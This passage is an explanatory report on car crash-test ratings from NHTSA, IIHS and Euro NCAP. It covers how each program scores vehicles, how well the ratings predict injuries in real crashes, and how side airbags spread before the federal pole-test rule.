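|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIC, 15-millisecond window | 560 | 700 | 840 | Above 840 |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g | 75 g | 90 g | Above 90 g |
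| Breastbone deflection | 50 mm | 60 mm | 75 mm | Above 75 mm |
| Stretching force on the neck | 2.6 kN | 3.3 kN | 4.0 kN | Above 4.0 kN |

A HIC of 700 over this window corresponds to about a 5 percent risk of severe injury. IIHS can also lower the head grade by one level if the head strikes a hard surface at more than 70 g, because HIC is a poor predictor of facial fractures and damage to weaker parts of the skull.

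Weaknesses in any component count as demerits, and the total determines the overall grade. A car can get a good overall grade without a good rating on every component. In side-test results that NHTSA reprinted in 2008, all six models had a good overall grade, but five were rated only "acceptable" for structure.

IIHS created its Top Safety Pick award in 2005 to cover several tests at once. To win, a model must reach a required grade in each test, so excellent side protection can't make up for a weak result in a frontal crash. IIHS later added a higher tier, Top Safety Pick+, and has repeatedly tightened the requirements, so an unchanged car can lose the award. The requirements now include headlights and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver does not respond.

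### Euro NCAP's single rating

Before 2009, Euro NCAP gave each car three separate ratings, for protecting adults, children and pedestrians. A carmaker could advertise five stars for adults and say nothing about a poor result for pedestrians. Van Ratingen and Williams write in *An Update on the Euro NCAP Safety Ratings Program* that the single rating that replaced them was meant to give a more balanced picture and make the scheme more flexible. The new rating also added a fourth area, "safety assist", for equipment such as seat-belt reminders, speed limiters and ESC.

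Euro NCAP scores a car in each area as a percentage of the available points. In the 2009 scheme, adult protection carried half the weight, child and pedestrian protection a fifth each, and safety assist a tenth. A car that scored 90 percent for adults, 80 percent for children, 20 percent for pedestrians and 80 percent for safety assist would have a weighted score of 45 + 16 + 4 + 8, or 73 percent, even though it does very little for pedestrians. Euro NCAP therefore sets a minimum in each area for each number of stars. A car that misses the five-star minimum for pedestrians can't have five stars, however well it protects the people inside. NHTSA has no such rule for its overall score, which is why a car with a three-star frontal result could earn five stars overall.

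In 2026 Euro NCAP replaced the four areas, which mostly reflected who was at risk, with four stages of a crash at which the car can help: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* credits the idea to William Haddon, the former head of NHTSA and IIHS, who studied crash injuries the way epidemiologists study disease.

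In the safe-driving stage, Euro NCAP now gives points for systems that monitor the driver's attention in real time. The crash-avoidance stage includes automatic braking and steering. For crash protection, Euro NCAP still relies mainly on physical tests, but it also uses computer simulations, checked against those tests, to cover more situations. The post-crash stage covers whether the car calls for help, whether rescuers can open the doors, whether a high-voltage battery is safe and how the car behaves under water.

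Euro NCAP regularly makes its highest grade, five stars, harder to earn, so a five-star car from 2010 might earn far fewer stars today. NHTSA instead decided in 2008 to keep the 15 percent baseline constant so that buyers could compare cars from different years.

### Choosing the crash, the speed and the dummy

A car's score depends on which crash the raters choose. Before the 2011 revision, NHTSA took the six models with good IIHS side grades and ran them sideways into a pole. Both bodies used a small female dummy in the driver's seat. In the Nissan Quest, the driver's head injury criterion (HIC) was 207 when IIHS's barrier hit the car and 5,694 in the pole test. In the Honda Pilot, it rose from 167 to 3,464. The limit for the pole test was 1,000, and both vehicles had curtain airbags. NHTSA calculated HIC over a longer time window than IIHS, but that can't explain gaps this large. The other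 four models stayed within the limit, so a buyer who looked only at IIHS's overall grades would have missed a very large difference in how well the six protected the driver's head in a pole crash.

The choice of frontal crash test is just as debatable. In the 1995 to 2004 crash data that NHTSA examined, belted front-seat occupants suffered 1,438 serious injuries in offset crashes and 1,310 in full-width ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to add an offset test. NHTSA declined to do so without more research, partly because carmakers might respond by stiffening the fronts of their cars, which could endanger people in the cars they hit.

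NHTSA rejected a 40 mph test for similar reasons. A slower test might have been more useful, since about 87 percent of the moderate or worse injuries in its 2007 breakdown by speed came from crashes in which the car's speed changed by 25 mph or less. But the agency decided it knew too little about how its dummies and risk curves would perform at lower speeds. The frontal stars are therefore most informative about a rare, violent crash, and real crash records are needed to judge how well they predict injuries in other crashes.

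The size of the dummy matters because a restraint that suits an average man may not suit a small woman. In its pole test, NHTSA puts the small female dummy in the driver's seat. Drivers no taller than 5 feet 4 inches make up about 28 percent of those killed or seriously injured in side crashes with narrow objects. Raters also decide whether to count injuries to people outside the car. Euro NCAP tested pedestrian protection long before NHTSA, which adopted most of the European methods in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice*.

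The frontal stars don't account for differences in weight between vehicles. Hitting a fixed wall at 35 mph is like hitting an identical car coming the other way at 35 mph. NHTSA therefore tells buyers to compare frontal and overall ratings only between vehicles of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other. Suppose a 3,000-pound car and a 4,500-pound SUV, both with five stars, meet head-on at 35 mph each and lock together. The wreck moves at 7 mph in the SUV's direction, so the SUV's velocity has changed by 28 mph and the car's by 42 mph, which is more than in its frontal test. In the side test, the same barrier hits every vehicle with the same force, so buyers can compare those ratings across weight classes.

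## Do better-rated cars protect people better in real crashes?

Researchers can check crash-test ratings against records of real crashes, but a car's record depends heavily on who drives it. Among 1985–87 models, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars, while the Volvo 740 and 760 had 60. Kahane (1994) quotes these IIHS figures in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* and attributes most of the ninefold difference to the drivers.

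Adjusting for the drivers' age and sex does not solve the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, but the Nova still came out about a third worse after IIHS made that adjustment and another for the size of the car.

If careful people tend to buy cars with good ratings, fewer people will die in those cars even if the ratings don't measure protection. Heavier cars also have an advantage in collisions. Newer cars, which tend to have better ratings, differ from older ones in their brakes, belts and airbags all at once.

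### Head-on collisions between belted drivers

In its spending act for fiscal year 1992, Congress directed NHTSA to find out whether its crash-test results predicted injuries and deaths on the road. Researchers had tried to answer this question since the program's early years, with little success. NHTSA's test uses belted dummies, and until states began passing seat-belt laws in the mid-1980s, too few belted people had serious crashes for a useful comparison.

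Kahane, who worked in NHTSA's evaluation division, studied head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, even if one was careful and the other was drunk and on the wrong side of the road, so who survives depends mainly on how well each car protects its driver, what the cars weigh, and the drivers' age and sex. He used records of fatal crashes to calculate how many deaths to expect from weight, age and sex alone. For fatal head-on collisions between belted 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars and belted 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, his formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men.

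He found 396 collisions between 1979–91 models in which both drivers wore belts, at least one died, and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents. In 125 of these, one car had recorded more than 56 g at the driver's chest in the test and the other had recorded 56 g or less. Eighty drivers died in the cars with high readings, against 68.2 expected. In the cars with lower readings, 74 died, against 77.6 expected. The reduction in risk for the better cars was:

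1 − (74 ÷ 80) ÷ (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 0.19, or 19 percent

Sorting the cars by head injury score (HIC) gave a 14 percent difference, and sorting them by thigh load gave 20 percent. The largest difference, 26 percent, came from a weighted score for all three parts of the body. That figure is probably too high, because Kahane chose the weights that best fitted these same crashes. He also chose the 56 g boundary because it gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size. But every method he tried gave a statistically significant difference, and his overall estimate is lower, at 15 to 25 percent.

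The thigh result is odd because leg injuries seldom kill. Kahane could not fully explain it, but he noted that a badly designed car tends to produce a high reading on some part of the dummy, though not always the same part.

HIC may have predicted deaths less well because it varies so much from test to test. When NHTSA crashed 14 Chevrolet Citations, all 1982 models, at three laboratories, the standard deviation of the driver's HIC was 26 percent of the average, compared with 10 percent for chest acceleration. In *Highway Safety*, GAO also questioned the consistency of the results and warned that they applied only to frontal crashes. Even so, its auditors, who had no stake in the program, found a statistically significant link between NHTSA's predicted injury risks and real death rates. Unlike Kahane, GAO compared deaths of belted drivers with the number of cars registered.

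Kahane's results distinguish poor cars from acceptable ones, but they do not show that cars with exceptionally good readings protected drivers better than cars with average readings. Once almost every car earned four or five stars, the comparison between average and exceptionally good cars was the one most buyers needed.

In 241 head-on collisions between a 1979–82 model and a 1983–91 model, the driver of the newer car also had a 22 percent lower risk of death after the same adjustments. Kahane did not attribute all of the improvement to the ratings, because the federal rule on airbags and automatic belts had also pushed carmakers to make cars safer.

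### Counting who gets hurt in which car

Swedish researchers have studied Euro NCAP's ratings with a simpler method, paired comparison. Suppose the police record 100 collisions between an invented Model A and other cars, and another 100 for an invented Model B. In each collision, at least one driver is badly hurt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both drivers badly hurt | 20 | 20 |
| Only this model's driver badly hurt | 20 | 40 |
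| Only the other car's driver badly hurt | 60 | 40 |
| Total hurt in this model | 40 | 60 |
| Total hurt in the other cars | 80 | 60 |
| Ratio of the two totals | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Model A's drivers have half the relative risk of Model B's. How often each model crashes does not affect this result. If Model A's owners drive badly and have twice as many collisions, every count doubles and the ratio stays at 0.50. The calculation does not require data on collisions that hurt nobody, and such data are usually unavailable.

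The ratio can still mislead. If Model A's drivers are younger, they may survive blows that would badly injure Model B's drivers. If Model A has a stiff front that injures people in the other car, those injuries also lower its ratio and make it look safer.

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, applied this method to drivers in Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000. From 15,901 collisions, they estimated that a difference of 100 kg from the average car weight changed a driver's risk by 7 percent, and they used this figure to remove the effect of weight. Their results for severe and fatal injuries were as follows.

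| Euro NCAP rating | Collisions | Average weight | Ratio before correction | Ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated, 1994 models or later | 1,227 | 1,332 kg | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 1,260 kg | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 1,450 kg | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 1,362 kg | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that three- and four-star cars were about 30 percent safer than two-star and unrated ones, but some of this difference came from weight. Drivers of three-star cars had a 34 percent lower risk than drivers of two-star cars before the correction for weight and a 16 percent lower risk after it, so about half of the three-star cars' advantage came from being heavier. After the correction, drivers of four-star cars had a 21 percent lower risk than drivers of two-star cars and a 29 percent lower risk than drivers of unrated ones, but these figures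 are based on only 59 collisions.

When Lie and Tingvall also counted minor injuries, they found no clear difference between the groups. This concerned them because the police count many neck injuries as minor, although some cause lasting disability. They urged Euro NCAP to pay more attention to such injuries. Euro NCAP added rear-end tests in 2009.

Lie worked for the Swedish National Road Administration, and the Swedish government had helped to set up Euro NCAP, so he was not disinterested. But he and Tingvall cautioned that a carmaker with high safety standards would generally do well in the tests anyway, and that a car designed purely to score well might not do well on the road.

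Later Swedish research could include five-star cars. By 2010, the risk of serious or fatal injury was 23 percent lower (±8 points) in five-star cars than in two-star ones, and the risk of death was 68 percent lower (±32 points). In 2019, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analyzed far more data, from 202,360 two-car crashes, in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*. Their estimate for serious and fatal injuries was almost the same, at 22 percent, but their estimate for deaths was only 40 percent (±16 points). For deaths, the 40 percent figure is the safer one to use. They also found a 42 percent lower risk of permanent medical impairment.

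The five-star cars in these comparisons are also generally newer than the two-star ones, so some of the difference must come from improvements that Euro NCAP did not test. The meaning of five stars changed too, as Euro NCAP made its tests harder.

A British analysis, *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010), found no statistically significant advantage for better-rated cars in deaths or serious injuries. It covered 1,259 cases from 1996 to 2008 in which the crash closely resembled one of Euro NCAP's tests, where the ratings should be most likely to hold. For serious head injuries in frontal crashes, drivers in one lower-rated group had 0.6 times the odds of drivers in the safest group, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.7.

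That interval is too wide to contradict the Swedish results. If better-rated cars cut the risk by 30 percent, drivers in the worse cars would have about 1.4 times the risk, which lies inside the interval. The British sample was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. Still, these data give no reason to expect the ratings to make a dramatic difference, even in crashes much like the tests.

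### Side crashes and the IIHS grades

IIHS's side grades are much more strongly linked to deaths. In *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, Teoh and Lund (2011) counted American drivers who died between 2000 and 2009 after an impact on the driver's side. They divided the deaths by the estimated number of drivers in police-reported crashes of that kind, then adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

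| Grade | Driver deaths | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Risk compared with poor, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | – |

Every vehicle in the analysis had standard side airbags for both head and torso, so the 70 percent comes from differences between vehicles with airbags rather than from the spread of airbags through the market at the time. Teoh and Lund found that the grade for the car's structure, which depends on how far the pillar between the doors moves inwards, had the strongest link with survival. The head-injury grade had no significant link, probably because the airbags had already raised every car's grade to at least acceptable.

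The grades in the table differ from the published ones buyers saw because Teoh and Lund left out the dummy in the back seat, whose injuries have no bearing on whether the driver survives. This moved many vehicles from poor to marginal. With the published grades, good vehicles still had a death rate 67 percent lower than poor ones before any adjustment, but marginal vehicles did slightly better than acceptable ones, with 126 deaths per 100,000 drivers compared with 135. Buyers could therefore rely more on the difference between good and poor than on the steps in between.

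Teoh and Lund worked for IIHS, so the institute was assessing its own test. Only eight of the 72 groups of models were rated poor and seven marginal, so a few unusual cars could have affected the results. The adjustments also leave out the age of the design. Vehicles with good side ratings had fewer deaths per registered vehicle in other kinds of crash too. Teoh and Lund took this as a sign that a strong body helps in any crash, which is plausible, but electronic stability control or more careful owners would produce the same pattern. However, these factors mostly affect how often a car crashes, so they are unlikely to explain the main result, a 70 percent difference among drivers who had already crashed.

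By the 2012–14 model years, 93 percent of vehicles earned a good side rating from IIHS. Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez (2015) studied 110 people who were seriously injured in side impacts of vehicles with that rating. Many were in crashes more severe than the IIHS test, or in vehicles that were struck farther forward than the test barrier hits. The researchers estimated that moving the barrier forward would be relevant to 28 percent of the cases, and a more severe test to 17 percent.

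The evidence for IIHS's frontal grades is weaker. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) describes a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, but the trend did not hold in every vehicle group and was not always statistically significant.

In 2012 IIHS added a harder test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) compared grades in this test with driver deaths in frontal crashes. The driver of a good-rated vehicle was 12 percent less likely to die than the driver of a poor-rated one. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) calls this a big reduction, which somewhat overstates it. But the figure covers all frontal crashes, and the test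 represents only some of them. Almost all vehicles were also earning good grades in the older frontal test by then, so even those rated poor in the new test offered reasonable protection.

### Is 35 mph the wrong speed?

In 2024 a former supporter of NHTSA's frontal test argued that it was no longer relevant to real crashes. He declared no conflict of interest, though he was also campaigning against NHTSA's plans for a new dummy and a new measure of brain injury.

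A car that hits the test wall at 35 mph bounces back, so its speed changes by about 39 mph. In American crash investigations from 1994 to 2015, frontal crashes with a change of 35 to 40 mph accounted for 0.33 percent of belted occupants' exposure to frontal crashes and 8.6 percent of their severe injuries. About half of the severe injuries happened in crashes with a change of less than 26 mph. One view is that carmakers have designed belts and airbags around one severe crash. Stiffer cars and restraints help at that speed, but in a milder crash they can put more force on the body than necessary.

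The critic supported this by comparing older and newer cars. The driver's HIC in the test was 76 percent lower in small and midsize cars of about 2020 than in those of about 1980. But in real frontal crashes, the risk of serious injury to belted drivers was 1.66 percent in models up to 1989 and 1.39 percent in models from 2010 onwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The 0.33 percent figure is a weaker criticism of the test than it sounds. Most crashes are mild and leave nobody badly hurt, so any test severe enough to be useful will represent a rare crash. Severe injuries were also spread fairly evenly over changes in speed from 10 to 45 mph, so a test at any one speed would match only a small share of them. It matters more whether a car that does well at 35 mph also does well in other crashes. The head-on collisions Kahane studied were far more varied than the test,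 and cars with better test readings still protected their drivers better. Lie and Tingvall found no sign that high-scoring cars did worse in milder crashes, although their method could not cover very mild ones.

The injury trend is a more serious objection, but the data are imprecise. The two risks have standard errors of 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points. If the estimates are independent, they are consistent with anything from a fall in risk of about 75 percent to a rise of about 40 percent, so they do not rule out the improvement Kahane measured.

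The claim that newer cars cause more injuries in milder crashes also depends partly on an assumption. The critic estimated that in crashes with a change in speed of 20 to 30 mph, the risk around 1990 was about 40 percent of the later risk. He had no earlier figures for crashes below 20 mph and assumed the same ratio. In his calculation, the extra low-speed injuries almost cancel out the gains at high speed, but about half of those extra injuries come from that assumption.

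Public Citizen made the opposite complaint, arguing from 2003 data that deadly frontal crashes happen disproportionately above the test speed. But its figures are for travel speed, which can be much higher than the change in speed during the crash. According to Kahane, the change in speed in NHTSA's test is close to the average for fatal frontal crashes. The test therefore seems well suited to preventing deaths but less suited to preventing injuries, many of which happen in slower crashes. In American data from 1994 to 1998, HIC and chest acceleration were poor predictors of brain and chest injuries, which supports the point about injuries.

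The critic has a stronger case against relying on a single crash with dummies of fixed sizes. Euro NCAP has moved away from this in its 2026 rules, which it says will assess protection for a wider range of body sizes to encourage restraints that adapt to the person and the crash. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives a similar reason, that further progress depends on accounting for real differences between occupants. Cars rated under these rules are too new for crash records to show whether the change works.

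### Drivers, passengers and pedestrians

IIHS's side grade has the strongest evidence behind it, for drivers hit on their own side. Euro NCAP's stars and NHTSA's early frontal results also separate safer groups of cars from more dangerous ones, but the differences are smaller and apply mainly to severe and fatal injuries. These two ratings are less reliable for comparing two particular models. Kahane, like Lie and Tingvall, warned that a car with a better score could still be less safe on the road.

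There is much less evidence that the American star ratings, which NHTSA revised for model year 2011, predict protection in real crashes, especially for women. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity in the Context of Gender Disparity* (Fu and Lee, 2022) examined 14,762 drivers of 2011–20 model cars in two-vehicle crashes in Maryland. Women were more likely than men to suffer severe injuries in cars with the same number of stars. Extra stars reduced the risk for most men, but for women the average reduction was only about 5 percent for the overall and frontal ratings, with wide variation in both directions.

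Those results warrant caution because more than 90 percent of the cars had four or five stars, which left few lower-rated cars for comparison. The model also estimated that drivers of cars more than six years old were 17.6 percent less likely to suffer severe injuries. This strange result suggests that the model did not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of their drivers. Fu and Lee's findings give buyers a reason to doubt that four or five stars mean much for women, but they do not prove that the ratings are useless.

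There is even less evidence about people in the back seat. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers involved in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Raneses and Pressley, 2015) found that IIHS side grades did not predict whether adults sitting there on the struck side survived. The study had only 172 such passengers in vehicles with grades, all from crashes in which somebody died. Crashes in which a well-built car saved the only person at risk were therefore not in the data, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

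The evidence is better for pedestrians. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues compared pedestrians hit by cars with one and two stars for pedestrian protection, where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results*. Those hit by two-star cars had a 17 percent lower average risk of at least 1 percent permanent impairment and a 38 percent lower risk of at least 10 percent impairment.

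## Did ratings put side airbags into cars before the law did?

By model year 2010, about 95 percent of new American vehicles had a side airbag that protects the head, although no law has ever strictly required one. Kahane (2014) points out in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Curtain and Side Air Bags* that NHTSA sets crash tests and lets carmakers choose the equipment. In model year 2011, NHTSA began phasing in a test that carmakers in practice need a head-protecting airbag to pass, a sideways crash into a pole.

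So the airbags came before the law took effect. Their cause is harder to identify, because carmakers came under several pressures within about fifteen months. In February 2003 the industry gave in to NHTSA's demands over the danger that SUVs pose to cars. IIHS began grading side crashes that year. In December carmakers made a voluntary commitment on side protection, and in May 2004 NHTSA proposed the pole test.

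### Counting the airbags

In model year 2003, 40 percent of the passenger vehicle models on sale in the United States offered head-protecting side airbags, according to IIHS research that the trade site Just Auto reported. They were standard on 24 percent of models and optional on 16 percent. By Kahane's count, only about 15 percent of vehicles actually had them.

Kahane worked from federal records of fatal crashes. He identified each vehicle's airbags from its model and identification number. Where a bag was optional and these didn't show whether the vehicle had it, he used trade yearbooks that list how many buyers chose it. The table below combines his categories, and "head-protecting" covers curtains, with or without a separate torso bag, and seat-mounted bags that protect both torso and head. The figures for models in 2005 and 2010 come from *Predicted availability of safety features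 on registered vehicles* (2012) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS that analyses insurers' data.

| Model year | Models with head-protecting airbag standard | Models with it optional | Vehicles with head-protecting airbag | Vehicles with torso airbag only | Vehicles with no side airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | – | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 2002 | – | – | 12% | 15% | 73% |
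| 2003 | 24% | 16% | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| 2004 | – | – | 19% | 8% | 72% |
| 2005 | 33% | 29% | 24% | 4% | 72% |
| 2006 | – | – | 34% | 3% | 64% |
| 2007 | – | – | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| 2008 | – | – | 67% | Under 1% | 32% |
| 2009 | – | – | 86% | Under 1% | 13% |
| 2010 | 88% | 3% | 95% | Under 1% | 5% |
| 2011 | – | – | 97% | None | 3% |

Compared with sales, fatal-crash data overrepresent models that attract reckless drivers and, if side airbags save lives, should slightly underrepresent vehicles that have them. In *An Evaluation of Side Impact Protection*, Kahane (2007) reported that nearly 20 percent of new cars had head-protecting airbags in model year 2003. The later figure of 15 percent also covers pickups, SUVs and vans, which may explain the difference. An error of a few percentage points either way would not change the trend.

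Counting models gives much higher figures than counting vehicles, partly because, as HLDI warns, new safety features usually appear first on luxury vehicles, which sell in small numbers. In model year 2005, 62 percent of models offered side airbags that protect the head, but only 24 percent of vehicles had them. In October 2006, Claims Journal reported that about four in five new cars and SUVs had these airbags "as standard or optional equipment". However, 34 percent of model year 2006 vehicles and 53 percent of model year 2007 vehicles had them.

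Between model years 2002 and 2005, the share of vehicles with no side airbag hardly changed. Carmakers were adding head protection to vehicles that already had torso bags, but they were also making some previously standard torso bags optional. Head protection then spread quickly, gaining 10 percentage points in model year 2006, 19 in 2007, 14 in 2008 and 19 in 2009.

### A crash that reached the head

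NHTSA already had a side-impact standard and, from late 1996, side-impact star ratings. In the standard's test, a moving barrier hits the side of the car at 33.5 mph, and for the ratings NHTSA ran the same test 5 mph faster. Neither set a limit on head injury, because NHTSA had decided that the head and neck of its side-impact dummy were not lifelike enough. It relied mainly on a chest injury score, the Thoracic Trauma Index.

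Carmakers could lower the chest score with stronger doors and padding. Four-door cars that met the standard without side airbags averaged 63, against a legal limit of 85. Those with side airbags averaged 48. Kahane thinks the stars may have encouraged carmakers to introduce torso bags sooner, because they usually improve the score a good deal. This is possible, but Volvo had made them standard on all its 1996 models before NHTSA published any side ratings, and torso bags on their own were never in more than 15 percent of vehicles.

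IIHS designed its 2003 test around a different danger, being hit by a tall vehicle. Such a vehicle can strike an occupant's head or come through the window area beside it, where door padding doesn't help. The federal barrier has a relatively low front. The IIHS barrier weighs 3,300 pounds, resembles the front of an SUV and hits the driver's side at 31 mph. The two dummies, one in the driver's seat and one behind it, are the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child.

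Early results suggested that side airbags helped. Among the small SUVs that IIHS tested in 2003, the three best performers had head-protecting side airbags and none of the seven worst did. This comparison doesn't show whether the better vehicles were also stronger.

In April 2004 IIHS published its first side crash-test results for cars, covering inexpensive midsize models, and Insurance Journal listed the grades. Side airbags were optional on three of the cars, and IIHS graded each of those cars with and without them.

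| Model | Without side airbags | With optional side airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | Poor | Good |
| Honda Accord | Poor | Good |
| Chevrolet Malibu | Poor | Acceptable |

Seven other designs also earned the lowest grade, among them the Nissan Altima, the Mazda 6 and the Hyundai Sonata, which shared its design with the Kia Optima. (Insurance Journal mentions ten, which seems to include the Camry, Accord and Malibu without airbags.)

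These pairs are the best evidence that side airbags in particular raised grades in the IIHS test. A Camry with the option had the same body as one without it, so the airbags must account for nearly all of the jump from poor to good. They didn't guarantee the top grade, as the Malibu's result shows, but no car in this class got above poor without them. Carmakers that wanted a good grade therefore had a fairly clear reason to fit them.

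It was less clear that the airbags had to be standard. When they are optional, IIHS first tests the car without them, and the carmaker can pay for a second vehicle to have the version with airbags rated too. The 2005 Toyota RAV4 was rated poor without side airbags and good with them. Only 34 percent of buyers got the version with airbags, according to HLDI's *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019). HLDI checked 26 vehicles with two ratings, and for 20 of them, fewer than half the buyers had chosen the airbags.

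Toyota could therefore truthfully advertise a model's good grade even though most customers bought the version rated poor. IIHS reduced this problem by publishing both grades, so a carmaker could remove the poor one only by making the airbags standard. Models with two grades became rarer over the following years as side airbags became standard. Embarrassment over the poor grades could explain this change, but so could a promise to install the airbags or the expectation of a law requiring them.

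### What the carmakers promised

The carmakers publicly committed to better side protection four months before IIHS published those grades, and they had agreed to work on it ten months before making that commitment.

The original concern was the mismatch between cars and the SUVs and pickups that hit them. Jeffrey Runge, a former emergency physician who ran NHTSA, had warned carmakers publicly and privately that the government would regulate if they did not act, though he preferred that they solve the problem themselves. Senator John McCain had planned a hearing on SUV safety. Hakim (2003), in the New York Times article *Automakers Agree to Voluntary Rules for S.U.V. Safety*, reported that the industry wrote to Runge on 13 February that it would work towards voluntary standards. Some executives told Hakim anonymously that they saw little choice and thought it better to get credit for making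 the changes.

Industry executives also told Hakim that the standards would probably lead to much wider use of airbags, especially those that protect the head. Critics doubted that an unenforceable promise would achieve much. IIHS had organised the conference that led to the plan, but its president, Brian O'Neill, said "I'm not going to be part of a charade" and threatened to withdraw if nothing came of it.

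The commitment followed on 4 December. The Auto Channel's *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment* (2003) lists 15 participating carmakers, which accounted for nearly all American sales. They promised that at least half of their vehicles would meet the new criteria for side crashes by September 2007, and all by September 2009. They also agreed to line up the front structures of tall and low vehicles for head-on crashes.

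This promise concerned the driver dummy's head, although news reports often described it as a promise to install side airbags. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact* (2007) sets out the criteria, which applied to cars and light trucks with a gross weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds.

| Deadline | Share of each maker's production | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
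| 1 September 2007 | At least 50% | Either a HIC of 1,000 or less (36-millisecond window) in an existing federal pole test, or a HIC of 779 or less (15-millisecond window) in the IIHS side test, with no direct contact between head and barrier |
| 1 September 2009 | 100% | A HIC of 779 or less (15-millisecond window) in the IIHS side test |

Under the agreement, a carmaker could exempt a vehicle if it decided that the vehicle could not practicably meet the criteria and would otherwise have to be withdrawn from the market. The agreement did not provide for outside review of that decision.

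By 2009, compliance with the commitment depended entirely on the IIHS test. IIHS had designed that test, graded cars in it and helped to write the agreement that used it, so it is hard to treat the ratings and the commitment as separate causes. But meeting the commitment was much easier than earning a good grade. IIHS also grades the car's structure and the dummies' other injuries, while the commitment limited only the driver dummy's head-injury reading, so a curtain airbag alone could be enough to meet it.

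Many carmakers fitted a curtain but no torso bag. The share of vehicles equipped this way rose from 6 percent in model year 2006 to 15 percent in 2007, just ahead of the first deadline, and was especially high among light trucks. It halved by 2011 as carmakers added torso bags. A carmaker aiming only for good grades might also have left the torso bag out of a tall, strong SUV, because the test barrier hits it lower down. Still, the timing suggests that the commitment influenced the equipment in some vehicles, separately from the grades.

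On 27 August 2009 the carmakers' two trade associations and IIHS announced that all of the participating makers' "applicable vehicles" would meet the criteria from 1 September (The Auto Channel, *Automakers Achieve Enhanced Safety with Voluntary Commitment's September 1st Milestone*, 2009). Adrian Lund, by then the president of IIHS, said the makers had done this faster than the government could have through regulation.

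Everyone who vouched for the result had a stake in it, but the installation figures make the claim believable. The share of vehicles with head-protecting airbags passed half in model year 2007 and reached 95 percent in 2010. By HLDI's count, about 9 percent of models in 2010 did not offer such an airbag even as an option. That does not prove anyone broke the promise, because "100 percent" did not cover heavy trucks or the vehicles that makers had excluded.

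### The pole test

NHTSA published its proposal on 17 May 2004, a month after the Camry and Accord results. In August 2005 Congress ordered the agency to complete a side-impact rule by July 2008, and from then on carmakers had to assume one was coming. NHTSA published the final rule on 11 September 2007.

The test propels the car sideways into a rigid pole at up to 20 mph. The car moves at an angle, so the dummy's head travels slightly forward as well as sideways, and a narrow airbag may miss it. NHTSA runs the test with one dummy the size of an average man and another the size of a small woman. It sets limits on injury to the head, chest and pelvis, and applies the test to trucks up to 10,000 pounds. A carmaker that had done only what it promised in 2003 could fail on several of these points.

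Under the 2007 schedule, 20 percent of each maker's light vehicles had to comply in the year starting September 2009, then 50 percent and 75 percent in the next two years, and all of them from September 2012. Heavier vehicles had an extra year to comply. The start later moved back, and Kahane dates the phase-in to model years 2011 to 2015.

NHTSA had proposed four years' notice before the phase-in began. It cut this to two years in the final rule, partly because carmakers' production plans showed that they were installing side airbags ahead of the proposed schedule. Their early use of the airbags therefore made an earlier legal deadline practicable, in addition to any effect the expected law had on them.

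The same plans are the closest thing to an official estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Seven makers, with about 90 percent of sales, told NHTSA what they intended to install up to model year 2011. For 2010, they planned to put head-protecting airbags in 90 percent of light vehicles and chest-protecting ones in 72 percent. These high rates are one reason the agency's estimates of what the rule would add fell sharply between the proposal and the final version.

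| | Proposal, 2004 | Final rule, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed side airbags without the rule | As in model year 2003 | As in makers' plans to model year 2011 |
| Lives saved per year | 1,027 | 311 |
| Serious injuries prevented per year | 999 | 361 |
| Average added cost per vehicle | $177 | $33 |

The estimate of lives saved fell partly because NHTSA assumed for the final rule that every new vehicle would have electronic stability control by 2011 and that this would prevent some of the side crashes.

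NHTSA had proposed the rule in 2004, so carmakers were planning for vehicles that would probably have to meet it. Their plans show what they would do after three years of expecting a rule, without any further push from the final one. With no prospect of a law, they might not have installed 90 percent of these airbags.

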